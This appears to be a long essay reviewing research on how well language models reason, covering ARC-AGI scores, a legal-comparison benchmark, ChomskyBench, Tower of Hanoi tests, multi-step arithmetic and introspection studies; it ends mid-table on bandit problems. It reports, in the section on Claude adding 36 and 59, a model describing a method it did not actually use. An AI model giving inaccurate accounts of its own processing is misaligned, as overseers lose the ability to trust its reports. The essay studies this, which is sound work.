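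A better measure is how often the other answers were wrong. In the published counts for the public puzzles, the five models that had written such a program misjudged 7 per cent of the pairs, invented a faulty pair 16 per cent of the time and failed to work backwards 10 per cent of the time. These models sometimes misused a rule they had stated exactly, but much less often than the older models in the potemkin benchmark misused concepts they had defined, though the tasks are too different for a precise comparison.

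The models had particular trouble detecting mistakes made by people. On the new puzzles, they accepted between 47 and 71 per cent of the wrong grids that human solvers or the puzzles' designers had produced, a far higher rate than for most kinds of computer-generated error. Human mistakes are often sensible misreadings of the rule. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (Ahn, Do and colleagues, 2026), 260 people attempted 75 ARC puzzles and solved 80 to 90 per cent of them, and many of those who failed the same puzzle gave the same wrong grid. This supports the assumption behind keystone questions that people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways.

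### What ARC-AGI scores show

Scores on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the first collection of ARC puzzles, rose from 3.0 per cent in May 2025 to 92.5 per cent in July 2026, a result verified by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark. The scores measure only whether the model produces the correct grids.

A score of 92.5 per cent limits how often a model can be relying on poor shortcuts. On ConceptARC, o3 produced the right grid 55 per cent of the time when it used a shortcut and 96 per cent of the time when it used the intended rule. At those rates, a model could score 92.5 per cent only if it used shortcuts on fewer than one puzzle in ten. But the rates come from an older model and easier puzzles, and a newer model's shortcuts may work more often, especially if its developers trained it on similar puzzles.

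In a small experiment with GPT-5.2, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits used to write out ARC puzzles with symbols such as "&" and "@", which leaves every puzzle logically unchanged. Averaged over two runs, the model's accuracy fell from 79 to 65 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23 to 15 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. They suggest that training on ARC puzzles had overfitted the model to the usual digits. Rows of punctuation may also simply be harder for a language model to read. Either way, the results suggest that some of the model's success depended on the choice of symbols, which has nothing to do with the rules.

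The rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores is strong evidence that models have become much better at producing the right grid for puzzles in this format. It doesn't show which rules the models used, and nobody appears to have published a classification of the rules behind the high scores of 2026. Researchers could produce one with modest effort by asking a current model to state its rule with each grid, then adding test grids on which the intended rule and the likely shortcuts give different answers.

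## Legal comparison and other tasks in graded levels

A model can solve a visual puzzle with the wrong rule, so a correct answer doesn't show how complex its reasoning was. A graded series of tasks can show more if each task requires the solver to use and combine the results of an easier one. If a program checks the answers, impressive wording doesn't raise the score. Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2026) built a series of this kind in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, based on an argument that lawyers make routinely.

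### One pair of cases at three levels

American courts usually follow earlier decisions, called precedents, in cases with similar facts. When a precedent would make a client lose, the client's lawyer looks for differences between the two cases that are important enough to justify a different result.

In the researchers' example, Company B once sued a former employee for taking trade secrets and lost because it had no security measures. Company A is now suing one of its former employees. Company A also had no security measures and had waived its employees' confidentiality agreement, but this employee knew the information was confidential. A model receives these facts as a list, each labelled with the side it favours.

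At the first level, the model lists the differences that count against following the precedent. Only the employee's knowledge qualifies. The waiver is also a difference, but it favours the defendant, who won the earlier case, so it gives the court no reason to decide the other way.

At the second level, the model identifies the role one difference plays in the argument, using a chart that links facts to broader legal concerns and those concerns to legal issues. The employee's knowledge helps Company A show that he had notice of confidentiality, which in turn helps show that the two had a confidential relationship. Company B had no evidence on either point, so Company A's lawyer can emphasise the difference.

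The defence could downplay the difference if some other fact had supported Company B on the same point. For example, if Company B's employee had signed a nondisclosure agreement, the defence could reply that Company B also had evidence of a confidential relationship and still lost. The precedent has no such fact. (The paper's appendix applies this check to the current case instead, which has no such fact either.) In harder examples, the model must also check whether the support is strong or weak, because weak support doesn't count when an opposing fact has strong support on the same concern.

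At the third level, the model finds every significant difference, meaning any that one side can emphasise and the other cannot downplay. The only such difference is the employee's knowledge, so Company A can argue that the precedent should not decide its case.

This pair illustrates the levels but would not separate them in a test, because a model that copied its first answer into the third would be right. The test pairs were harder, with four facts in each case. In one pair, the cases differed in four ways, at least two of which were not significant.

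The whole exercise compares two cases within one body of law, so it is probably at the systematic order in Commons's scheme, one order below comparing two bodies of law as wholes.

### Errors that multiply

The study tested five reasoning models and one ordinary model, all released in 2025, on 253 examples at each level. A program worked out the correct answers from the rules. The last column of the table is calculated from the second-level scores, as explained below.

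| Model | Lists the differences | Judges one difference | Finds all significant differences | Four independent judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% | 23% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 86% | 22% | 54% |
| Qwen3 (reasoning) | 100% | 79% | 34% | 38% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 77% | 23% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 65% | 11% | 18% |
| Qwen3 (ordinary) | 100% | 30% | 0% | 1% |

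The ordinary Qwen3 model's score of 30 per cent is hard to interpret because the paper's scoring rule doesn't match its printed prompt. The rule requires two yes-or-no answers about each difference, and guessing would get both right a quarter of the time. The prompt asks for only one answer, which guessing would get right half the time.

Zhang and colleagues describe the fall at the third level as a collapse and conclude that models struggle to integrate several steps of reasoning. But at that level a wrong judgement about one difference made the whole answer wrong, so scores would fall even if combining results were no harder than producing them. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time on each of three steps will get all three right only 0.9³ ≈ 73 per cent of the time.

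Commons's scheme also supports this explanation. A model can complete the third level by repeating the second-level judgement for each difference and listing those that pass. It can take the differences in any sequence, so the repetition forms a chain and does not raise the order of the task. Moving from the first level to the second requires coordination, because the model has to relate a difference to a legal concern, to opposing facts and to the other case. The reasoning models' fall from 100 per cent at the first level to between 65 and 92 per cent at the second is therefore better evidence of difficulty with higher-order reasoning than the larger fall at the third.

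The last column of the table shows how often a model would find all the significant differences if every pair had four differences and it judged each independently, with its second-level accuracy. The compounding of these errors would explain most of the fall in accuracy for gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the reasoning version of Qwen3, but not for GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two cases with four facts each can have at most eight differences, and even with eight, GPT-5 would get 52 per cent right if it judged each independently.

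This estimate is rough because the paper doesn't report the average number of differences per pair. The researchers also generated examples to suit each level, so the third-level examples may have contained harder differences.

A better test would use the same case pairs at the second and third levels. The model would judge each difference in a separate query, and a program would combine its judgements into a list. The model would also attempt the whole task in one go. Equal scores would mean the failures at the third level were accumulated mistakes from the second. If the model did worse in one go, researchers could give it an equally long task made of simple, unrelated steps. Doing well on that task would suggest the model had trouble with coordination rather than length.

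In one published transcript, the current defendant's product was identical to the plaintiff's, and gpt-oss-120b correctly listed this as a difference between the cases. It then wrongly called the difference significant because it missed one link in the chart: the defendant in the precedent had used invasive techniques to get the information, which supported that plaintiff on the same legal issue. The model otherwise applied the rule correctly.

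### What longer reasoning did

The models wrote much more at the higher levels. GPT-5's reasoning transcripts averaged 487 tokens at the first level and 7,025 at the third. At the second level, they averaged 4,456 tokens when its answer was wrong and 3,081 when it was right.

Only three of the five reasoning models clearly spent more effort on wrong answers, although Zhang and colleagues write that models do so consistently. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned slightly longer before right answers at both levels, and Gemini 2.5 Flash spent practically the same effort on right and wrong answers at the third level.

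The pattern doesn't show that long reasoning causes mistakes, since hard cases could cause both. The reasoning version of Qwen3 did far better than the other version at the second and third levels, which suggests that reasoning helped a great deal. At the third level, it also wrote the longest transcripts of any model and had the best score. To find out whether extra reasoning ever hurts, researchers would need to vary how much the same model can reason on the same cases.

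### Tasks graded by the memory they need

Computer science has its own way of grading tasks. A formal language is a set of strings that follow a rule, such as any number of a's followed by the same number of b's. In the 1950s, the linguist Noam Chomsky ranked these languages by the kind of rule that defines them, and each rank corresponds to a machine with a certain kind of memory. A machine with a fixed amount of memory cannot recognise the language in the example, because the number of a's can exceed what it can store.

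*Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (Dong, Xiao and colleagues, April 2026) presents ChomskyBench, a set of 115 tasks from all the ranks. In one task, a model had to simulate a machine that checks whether "abba" reads the same backwards, then give the number of steps, the machine's final state and how many of each of two kinds of mark the machine left. A program checked the answers, and every part had to be right. The last column gives the simple average of the 12 models' published scores.

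| Class of language | Memory the machine needs | GPT-5 | OpenAI o3 | All 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | A fixed amount | 25% | 33% | 22% |
| Context-free, deterministic | A stack, in which only the top item is available | 7% | 21% | 13% |
| Context-free, non-deterministic | A stack, with several possible moves to explore | 19% | 29% | 16% |
| Context-sensitive | As much as the length of the input allows | 21% | 25% | 10% |
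| Recursively enumerable | An unlimited amount | 22% | 22% | 11% |

Dong and colleagues report a "sharp, monotonic decrease" in performance from the simplest class to the most complex, but the averages fall overall without falling steadily, and the pattern varies between models. GPT-5 did almost as well on the most complex class as on the simplest, and DeepSeek V3.1 did worst on the simplest. No model got half of the regular tasks right, so most of the difficulty must come from something that all the classes share.

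The grading also applies to a whole language rather than a single question. Recognising every string of matching a's and b's takes unlimited memory, but a fixed amount is enough for any string of four letters. A question from a high class can therefore be easier than one from a low class. In Commons's scheme, a higher order requires a solver to combine results from a lower one, but a higher class of language does not always require this.

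The researchers controlled for string length, which the legal study did not, by using strings of overlapping lengths in all the classes. They report that performance fell more between classes than it did with length inside a class. But strings of the same length can require different numbers of steps. A machine that runs back and forth over a short string can take more steps than one that reads a long string once, so multiplying errors could still explain some of the difference between classes.

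Results from repeated attempts give some support to that explanation. DeepSeek V3.1 solved 9 per cent of the context-sensitive tasks in a single attempt, but 44 per cent at least once in 32 attempts. Some of these correct answers may have been lucky, but a model that could not coordinate the steps should gain little from more attempts, unlike one that makes occasional slips.

ChomskyBench also partly compares describing with performing. DeepSeek V3.1 rated wrong answers by seven models, including its own, on a scale from 1 to 5. All seven scored higher for using the terminology of abstract machines correctly than for applying the rules. GPT-4o, for example, scored 4.09 for terminology and 3.21 for application. Dong and colleagues conclude that the models understood the rules but failed to execute them.

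This is weaker evidence than a paired test would give. The judge was given only wrong answers, so low scores for application were to be expected. It may also have scored answers higher for their vocabulary, as other LLM judges do.

### Comparing whole systems

A metasystematic task requires comparing whole systems by their properties, and neither of these benchmarks clearly requires a model to do that. Commons, Richards and Kuhn (1982), in *Systematic and Metasystematic Reasoning*, gave students a problem that does. The students had to read four stories and decide which were most alike and which were most different, judging only by the order in which each story ranks things.

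| Story | Single items, best or heaviest first | Pairs, best or heaviest first |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A president values three states | Indiana, then Oregon and Washington equally | Washington and Indiana; Oregon and Indiana; Oregon and Washington |
| 2. A gambler chooses casino chips | Gold, silver, bronze | Gold and silver; gold and bronze; silver and bronze |
| 3. A diner chooses dishes | Curry, birani, alu paratha | Curry and birani; curry and alu paratha; birani and alu paratha; then curry and birani again |
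| 4. A jeweller weighs old jewellery | Necklace, pin, earring | Not stated |

In the fourth story, the solver has to use a rule to work out the order of the pairs. When one pan of the jeweller's scale is heavier, adding the same kind of object to both pans keeps that pan heavier. A necklace outweighs a pin, so a necklace and an earring outweigh a pin and an earring. A pin outweighs an earring, so a necklace and a pin outweigh a necklace and an earring. The order of the pairs therefore matches the order in the second story.

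Both stories also leave the same comparison open. The gambler can't decide between a gold chip and the other two together, and it is unknown whether a necklace outweighs a pin and an earring. So the second and fourth stories are the same system with different contents.

The other two stories break the jeweller's rule. Oregon and Washington are equal in the first story, but adding Indiana to each makes them unequal. The third differs most because its pairwise preferences run in a circle, so they give no consistent order.

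The problem is useful because simpler reasoning leads to a different answer. One student grouped the first three stories together because they concern people's opinions, while the fourth concerns facts. That distinction is accurate but has nothing to do with the orderings. Another wrote out most of the orderings and noticed the contradiction in the third story, but compared the stories two at a time and chose the first and second as most alike. The best answers took a property, such as obeying the jeweller's rule, and checked all four stories against it.

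Only 2 of 39 undergraduates reached a metasystematic level, compared with 27 of 71 graduate students. The students were volunteers at private universities. Scoring took some judgement, and before discussing their differences, pairs of raters agreed on 76 per cent of answers in one comparison and 62 per cent in another.

Critics have suggested that the stages above formal reasoning are still formal reasoning, or that nobody has specified them well enough to tell the difference. Commons, Ross and Miller reject this objection in *Why Postformal Stages of Development are not Formal, but Postformal*. The story problem would be a good test for language models whichever side is right, because choosing the second and fourth stories for a sound reason requires comparing their structures.

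No published study appears to have given the four-story problem to a language model. The original wording would make a poor test, because it has been in print since 1982 and models may have trained on it. But a program could generate new orderings and attach new stories to them. For example, it could give two stories about food different structures, and make a story about weights share a structure with one of them. A model that matched stories by topic would then give a predictable wrong answer.

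Some prompts instead ask a model to describe the assumptions, or paradigm, behind its own reasoning. One set has seven questions, including what an approach assumes to be real, what it counts as knowledge and what it makes invisible. A model could answer fluently by drawing on the philosophy of science, and there is no answer key for checking whether its answers are true of its own reasoning. The questions' author offers them for teaching, not as a validated test, and treats any answer from a model as specification gaming, which means satisfying the wording of a request without achieving its purpose.

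### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematics can make the comparison of systems exact. To prove that the second and fourth stories have the same structure, a solver can match gold with the necklace, silver with the pin and bronze with the earring. Each story allows eight combinations of items, including none, so there are 28 pairs of combinations to compare. The proof is complete if each comparison has the same result in both stories or is undetermined in both. A proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, could verify this without any need to assess the model's prose.

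Progress in mathematics is also the strongest evidence against a general claim that language models cannot coordinate results. Their mathematical performance improved greatly in 2026, including on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of research-level problems. Solving such problems usually takes several results that depend on one another. However, FrontierMath checks final answers, not proofs, so a correct answer may not show how the model reached it.

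A formally verified proof is better evidence, because the checker rejects any proof with an invalid step. A long proof typically establishes intermediate results and then combines them to prove the theorem. If a model can produce such a proof for a theorem whose proof is not in its training data, it has performed the coordination, however it describes its method. The proof would also show that errors need not multiply as the formula predicts, because the formula assumes that the model never corrects a mistake.

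Verification shows that a model can find a proof but not how reliably, because the model may submit hundreds of attempts before the checker accepts one. The formal statement may also differ from the theorem people meant to prove. A long proof can consist mostly of routine steps, so its length doesn't establish its order of complexity. To measure that order, someone has to examine whether the proof compares whole systems, as the proof about chips and jewellery does, or only works within one.

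## Explaining a procedure and carrying it out

One way to compare 9.11 with 9.9 is to write 9.9 as 9.90 and compare the digits from the left. The numbers first differ in the tenths, where 9.90 has a 9 and 9.11 has a 1, so 9.9 is larger. Zhang (2025) reports in *Comprehension Without Competence* that Claude Sonnet 4 explained this method correctly, using the same two numbers as its worked example. But when asked whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11, the model answered that 9.11 is larger. The reason it gave, that 90 is greater than 11 in the hundredths place, supports the opposite answer.

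A model that fails to prove a theorem may not have found a method. Here Claude could already explain the method and just had to follow it, so the failure seems to lie only in carrying it out. But Claude could carry out the procedure at least while it was writing out the steps, since it compared the two numbers correctly in its worked example.

### The claim of separate pathways

Zhang argues that language models use separate pathways to explain a procedure and to carry it out, and that this separation comes from how developers build and train the models.

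Training gives each token a single starting representation, which is used in every context where the token occurs. This affects how a model represents numbers, because "9.11" occurs in dates as well as in sums. Llama 2, a small model from 2023, continued "9.11 is a" with words such as "day" and "tragedy", but continued "9.9 is a" with "number" and "decimal".

The second part is that the layers that would have to multiply cannot do so exactly, so they memorise results instead. Zhang proves that such a layer cannot multiply numbers of unlimited size, which leaves open whether a model can multiply small numbers digit by digit. The paper also wrongly places multiplication outside TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, which would put it beyond a single pass through a model. Theorists have known since the 1980s that such circuits can multiply whole numbers.

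The third part is the claim about pathways, that a model learns to predict both explanations of multiplication and worked results, but nothing in its training makes one guide the other. To test this, Zhang wrote 250 arithmetic problems in three forms: an instruction ("To multiply 56 and 76, first break one number into parts"), an equation (56 × 76 = 4256) and a sentence about a worker who makes 56 parts a day. Inside Llama 2, the representations of the instructions clustered well apart from those of the other two forms.

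This shows that the model represents these kinds of text differently, which it must do to predict them well. It would probably also represent a recipe and a shopping list for the same cake differently. The equations included their answers, so the model was reading results rather than calculating them. Disrupting one group of representations and finding the other ability intact would be evidence of separate pathways, but Zhang did not run this experiment.

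In a further experiment, three models multiplied pairs of numbers without tools, first directly and then with the procedure in the prompt. For 93,810 × 24,592, the procedure was to multiply 93,810 by 2, 90, 500, 4,000 and 20,000 and then add the five products.

| Correct answers | Five digits, direct | Five digits, procedure supplied | Ten digits, procedure supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.5% | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
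| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 1 of 20 | 0 of 21 |

With five-digit numbers, the procedure raised Claude's accuracy from about 10 per cent to 100 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that instructions cannot guide execution. With ten-digit numbers, every model failed, although Claude and Gemini still got at least 95 per cent of the individual products right. Nearly all the failures came in the final sum, which the sample prompt leaves as one line even though it divides the multiplication into small steps. Zhang calls the procedure perfect, but a fairer test would have divided the addition too.

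Zhang also cited a score below 3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 as a sign of what this kind of model cannot do. Later models solved most of those puzzles, so low scores in 2025 were a poor guide to permanent limits.

### Five levels of understanding an algorithm

One can ask for more than an explanation or an answer. *Does GPT Really Get It?* (Reid and Vempala, 2025) sets out five levels of understanding for algorithms, which are exact procedures for solving a type of problem. One of its examples is Euclid's algorithm for finding the largest number that divides two others. The algorithm divides the larger number by the smaller, replaces the larger with the remainder, and repeats until the remainder is zero. The questions in this table are adapted from the paper, with answers added.

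| Level | What the solver must do | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solve a simple case | What is the largest common divisor of 24 and 15? | 3 |
| 2 | Solve a case and show each step | The same for 948 and 462 | 948 = 2 × 462 + 24; 462 = 19 × 24 + 6; 24 = 4 × 6; so 6 |
| 3 | Write instructions for every case | Write a program that does this | A few lines of code |
| 4 | Find a case with a given property, or explain the algorithm to a particular audience | Which number below 55 takes the most steps when paired with 55? | 34 |
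| 5 | Work out what changes when the algorithm or the input changes | Does doubling the larger number always add steps? | No: 3 and 2 take two divisions, but 6 and 2 take one |

The fourth answer is 34 because 34 and 55 are consecutive numbers in the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The smaller number goes into the larger only once, so the numbers shrink as slowly as possible.

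The scale tests both performing a procedure, at levels 1 and 2, and describing it, by writing a program at level 3 and explaining the algorithm at level 4. Finding an example or a counterexample at the upper levels is again performing, but harder. Reid and Vempala point out that a fixed script could pass the first three levels.

Thirty-four students at a university known for computer science received questions on Euclid's algorithm or on Ford–Fulkerson, a method for finding how much can flow through a network of pipes. The analysis covered the 23 who said they understood the algorithm and answered at least half the questions. Average scores fell steadily from the first level to the fifth, and doctoral students did better than undergraduates at the top two levels, as one would expect if the levels measure depth of understanding.

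GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored higher than GPT-3.5 at every level, and GPT-4 came close to the doctoral students except at level 5. The models did better at writing code than at working through a case, whereas the students did better at working through a case. The models could describe the algorithm in general terms more reliably than they could follow it, as one would expect if they had learned from many published programs.

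One question asked for a network on which Ford–Fulkerson would find exactly six paths before stopping. The easy answer is six paths from the source to the sink, each through its own node. Six of nine students gave this answer and the other three did not try. None of the GPT models' networks needed six paths, and all those the researchers reviewed were too small to allow more than five. In another reply, GPT-3.5 concluded that 2 is not equal to 2 when it offered a counterexample to a true statement about common divisors.

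The study is small, tired students may have scored below their ability, and the models are long out of date. Its design is still useful because it tests describing and performing on the same algorithm and gives people the same questions as the models. On Ford–Fulkerson, the models did better on questions about language than on comparable questions about mathematics. The students did not, which makes it less likely that the models' gap came from the mathematics questions being harder.

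### Following written steps

A model that makes mistakes with Euclid's algorithm may have misremembered it. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) ruled this out by writing every step into the prompt. Here is one of their procedures, with invented starting numbers. The model receives the steps, but not the results shown at the right, and must return the last value.

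```
Start:   S1 = 4, S2 = 2
Step 1:  S3 = S1 + S2      (6)
Step 2:  S4 = S3 - S2      (4)
Step 3:  S5 = S4 / S2      (2)
Step 4:  S6 = S5 * S3      (12)
Step 5:  S7 = S6 - S4      (8)
```

The procedures ran from 5 to 95 steps. The researchers tested 15 open-weight models, from one with 1.5 billion parameters to Kimi K2.5 with about a trillion, on 55,000 examples. On average, the first answer was right for 63 per cent of the 5-step procedures and 20 per cent of the 95-step ones.

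A constant error rate per step does not explain these averages. A success rate of 63 per cent over five steps would mean about 91 per cent accuracy per step, and at that rate a model would almost never complete 95 steps correctly (0.912⁹⁵ ≈ 0.0002). The averages combine strong models with weak ones and easy operations with hard ones. Some pairings of model and operation probably stayed accurate over long procedures, while others failed from the start, as Mistral 7B and Olmo 3 7B mostly did.

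The kinds of error matter more than the totals:

- Many replies had no answer in the required format. The share with a readable answer fell by about 25 percentage points between the shortest and longest procedures.
- Models skipped steps. The share of replies with exactly the right number of steps fell by 57 points for one 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, mostly because it wrote too few.
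- Models had trouble retrieving earlier results. When a step could use values from up to seven steps back, accuracy was about 24 points lower than when it used the most recent ones.
- Models almost never corrected a wrong first answer later in the same reply.

The third of these is the best evidence that length is not the only difficulty, because it compares procedures with the same numbers of steps. The model has to keep track of many results and pick out the right two. The first two are harder to interpret because a program counted the steps by searching for the word "Step" and a number. A model that did two steps in one line would therefore seem to have skipped one.

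Some of the arithmetic was also unreasonable, with repeated multiplication producing numbers above 10¹⁹⁰. Models did about 35 points worse on multiplication and division than on addition and subtraction. The published program that computes the correct answers appears to skip any step it cannot carry out, such as a division by zero, and may then record an earlier value as correct. Such cases are more likely in long procedures, so part of the decline may come from the scoring. Panda and colleagues did not test the leading commercial models, so their results provide little evidence about how those would perform.

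### The Tower of Hanoi

The best-known test of this kind uses a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The method is to move all but the largest disk to the middle peg, move the largest to the third peg, and then move the others on top of it. Moving the smaller stack is the same puzzle with one disk fewer, so the solver repeats the method until only one disk is left. With N disks this takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, or 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

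In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked models to list every move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk puzzle when it reasoned first, but reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks and soon failed every time as more disks were added. As the puzzles approached this size, the models also began to write shorter reasoning transcripts, although they had room to write much more.

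In a second version, the researchers put the method in the prompt as pseudocode, a program written in near-English. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks, which suggests that the models had difficulty carrying out the method rather than finding it. They probably knew the method already, since the puzzle appears in many programming textbooks.

The researchers report the same result for a second puzzle, in which red and blue checkers swap places along a line. This is weaker evidence, because the algorithm they supplied is a search that tries every possible move and goes back when it gets stuck, so the model still has to find the solution.

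Critics quickly raised two objections, most prominently in a comment that Alex Lawsen wrote with the language model Claude Opus and later described as a joke. The first was that the lists of moves were too long for the models to write out. At about ten tokens per move, 15 disks would take about 330,000 tokens, but the models were limited to 64,000. In response, Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks. The objection does not explain the failures at eight disks, where the full list of 255 moves needs only about 2,500 tokens and models typically made their first mistake around move 40.

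Claude must have made more mistakes per move on larger puzzles. If the rate were constant and the first mistake typically came around move 40, Claude would have failed more than a third of the time on the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, yet it almost always solved it. In one case it made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. Under the standard method, the first 1,023 moves for twelve disks are the solution for ten. A solver following that method would have written the same moves both times, so the model was either not following it or not following it reliably.

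The second objection concerned another puzzle, in which actors and their agents cross a river and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is also present. The original tests included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three people, which have no solution. Shojaee and colleagues now use only puzzles with fewer than six pairs, and note that models already failed at three pairs, where a solution takes 11 moves.

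In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated both tests. Models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could solve it in stages. But they solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when the test included only solvable puzzles. Even puzzles this large are easy with a boat that holds four, though, because one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time.

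### With code, and with newer models

Lawsen and Claude Opus also reported in their comment that models did well when asked for a program that prints the solution. According to Zhang, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 all achieved high accuracy on 15 disks this way, using fewer than 5,000 tokens.

When a model writes a program for the Tower of Hanoi, it describes the method precisely enough for a computer to follow. Shojaee and colleagues refuse to count the program because the computer, not the model, carries out the steps. They compare this to a student answering an integration question with software. The program is the better answer for a user who wants the moves, and a person who had to list 32,767 moves would be sensible to write one too. But it doesn't show whether the model can follow a procedure it has described.

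More recent results without code are better. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to look up a series of words and keep a running total of their numbers. GPT-5 completed more than 1,000 steps in a single reply, and Claude Sonnet 4 about 430. The researchers also found that models made more mistakes when the context contained their earlier mistakes, though reasoning models largely avoided this. This effect could help explain why errors in older models multiplied faster than a constant error rate would predict.

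Dividing the work into single steps helps even more. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) had GPT-4.1 mini solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each request supplied the rule and the current position and asked for one move. Voting among repeated answers removed the errors, and every move was correct. The small model could therefore apply the rule to any position it met, but it could not keep doing so on its own within one long reply.

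No published study appears to have rerun the original puzzles on the leading models of late 2026. The failure at eight disks was found in models from early 2025, and the later results are evidence against it being a fixed limit of language models.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

All these tests infer what a model did from what it wrote. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic directly studied the computation Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59 without writing any intermediate steps. They identified features, patterns of internal activity that each correspond to something recognisable, such as "a number ending in 6", and traced which features influenced which others in producing the answer.

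The model used two paths at once.

1. On the approximate path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activated a feature for a total near 92.
2. On the last-digit path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated one for a total ending in 5.
3. Near the end, the paths combined. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

Claude's computation has no step that corresponds to carrying the one. In the school method for 36 + 59, the solver adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes 5, carries 1, and adds it to the 3 and the 5 to get 9 tens. Without the carried 1, the answer would be 85. In Claude, the approximate path replaced the carry by putting the total near 92, which is close enough to 95 but too far from 85.

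When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it said it had used the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That method is valid and the model's answer, 95, is correct, so the model would have passed both parts of a paired test that judged only its answers. However, its description did not match the process it had used. The output doesn't reveal this mismatch, as it would if the model stated the best choice and then made another.

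The case gives Zhang's proposal its best support. Lindsey and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, in which the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text and learned to add through whatever adjustments reduced its errors. But the case doesn't support the further claim that models can only memorise results. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" also became active in quite different texts, including a citation in which the model had to predict the year of a journal volume. A feature that works for any such pair, in any context where the sum is needed, is more general than a stored answer to 36 + 59.

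One traced sum is limited evidence. The researchers studied a simplified copy of the model that reproduces only part of its activity, and they say their method gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The finding also concerns mental arithmetic. When a model instead writes out a column addition, it can use each written digit to produce the next, so the written method can be part of how it gets the answer.

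The question "How did you get that?" was also ambiguous, because it can be a request for a justification, and the school method is a good justification. People answer such questions in a similar way. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the right, but said they chose it for its quality, and none mentioned its position.

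### Reports of a model's own processing

The addition case shows that a model's account of its processing can be wrong, but not that such accounts always are. Later studies have found evidence on both sides. A good test needs a fact about the model that it could not have learned from textbooks, because Claude's wrong account of carrying the 1 was a textbook answer. Finding reflective phrases in a reasoning transcript can't replace such a test.

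In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Song, Hu and Mahowald asked 21 open-weight models questions such as which of two sentences was more grammatical. They compared the answers with the probabilities each model gave to words and sentences. If a model had special access to its own workings, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match a very similar model's. The researchers found no evidence that they did.

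Plunkett, Morris and colleagues obtained a more favourable result in *Self-Interpretability* (2025). They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices, such as between two flats, according to randomly chosen weights. For example, a model might learn to give natural light a large weight and quiet a small one. The training data included choices but never stated the weights. When the researchers asked how much each feature mattered, the models' accuracy in reporting their learned weights was well above chance. Further training on accurate reports made the models' reports more accurate, including for choices they had not been trained to make.

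The weights were random, so the models could not have copied them from a general account of how people choose flats. This is evidence that a model can describe something that governs its decisions. It does not show that the model observes a decision as it happens, because training may have created the habit and the ability to describe it at the same time.

Lindsey tested that possibility more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the internal activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation. He then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. At the most effective setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, and it reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection.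 It sometimes reported the injection before the concept had affected its text, so in those cases it could not have inferred the answer from that text.

A success rate of one in five is better than chance, but far too low for anyone to rely on a model's account of itself. Both favourable results concern a single concept or a set of preferences, which a model can report in a word or a number. To report how it reached 95, a model would have to describe two paths and how they combine, which is a way of adding that few textbooks teach.

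## Stating the best choice and choosing otherwise

When Claude added 36 and 59, it got the right answer but described the wrong method. Models also make the opposite mistake, working out which option is best and then choosing another. Researchers call this the knowing–doing gap. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) uses the term "judgment–action gap" for similar cases in which a model's choices don't match its moral reasons. The knowing–doing gap is easiest to measure when a formula gives the best choice.

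### Buttons with unknown payoffs

Suppose a player has 50 presses to share among several buttons. Each button's rewards vary randomly around its own average, which the player doesn't know. This is a bandit problem, named after slot machines, which are also called "one-armed bandits". The greedy choice is to press the button with the highest average reward so far, but this can miss a good button that gave a low reward on its first press or that the player never tried.

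The Upper Confidence Bound rule (UCB) adds a bonus for buttons that the player has pressed less often:

UCB value = average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of presses so far, n is the number of presses of this button, and ln is the natural logarithm. The player presses the button with the highest value. For an untried button n is 0, which makes the bonus infinite, so the player tries every button once before repeating any.

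This invented example shows three buttons after 14 presses.

| Button | Presses | Average reward | Bonus | UCB value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 8 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 1.51 |
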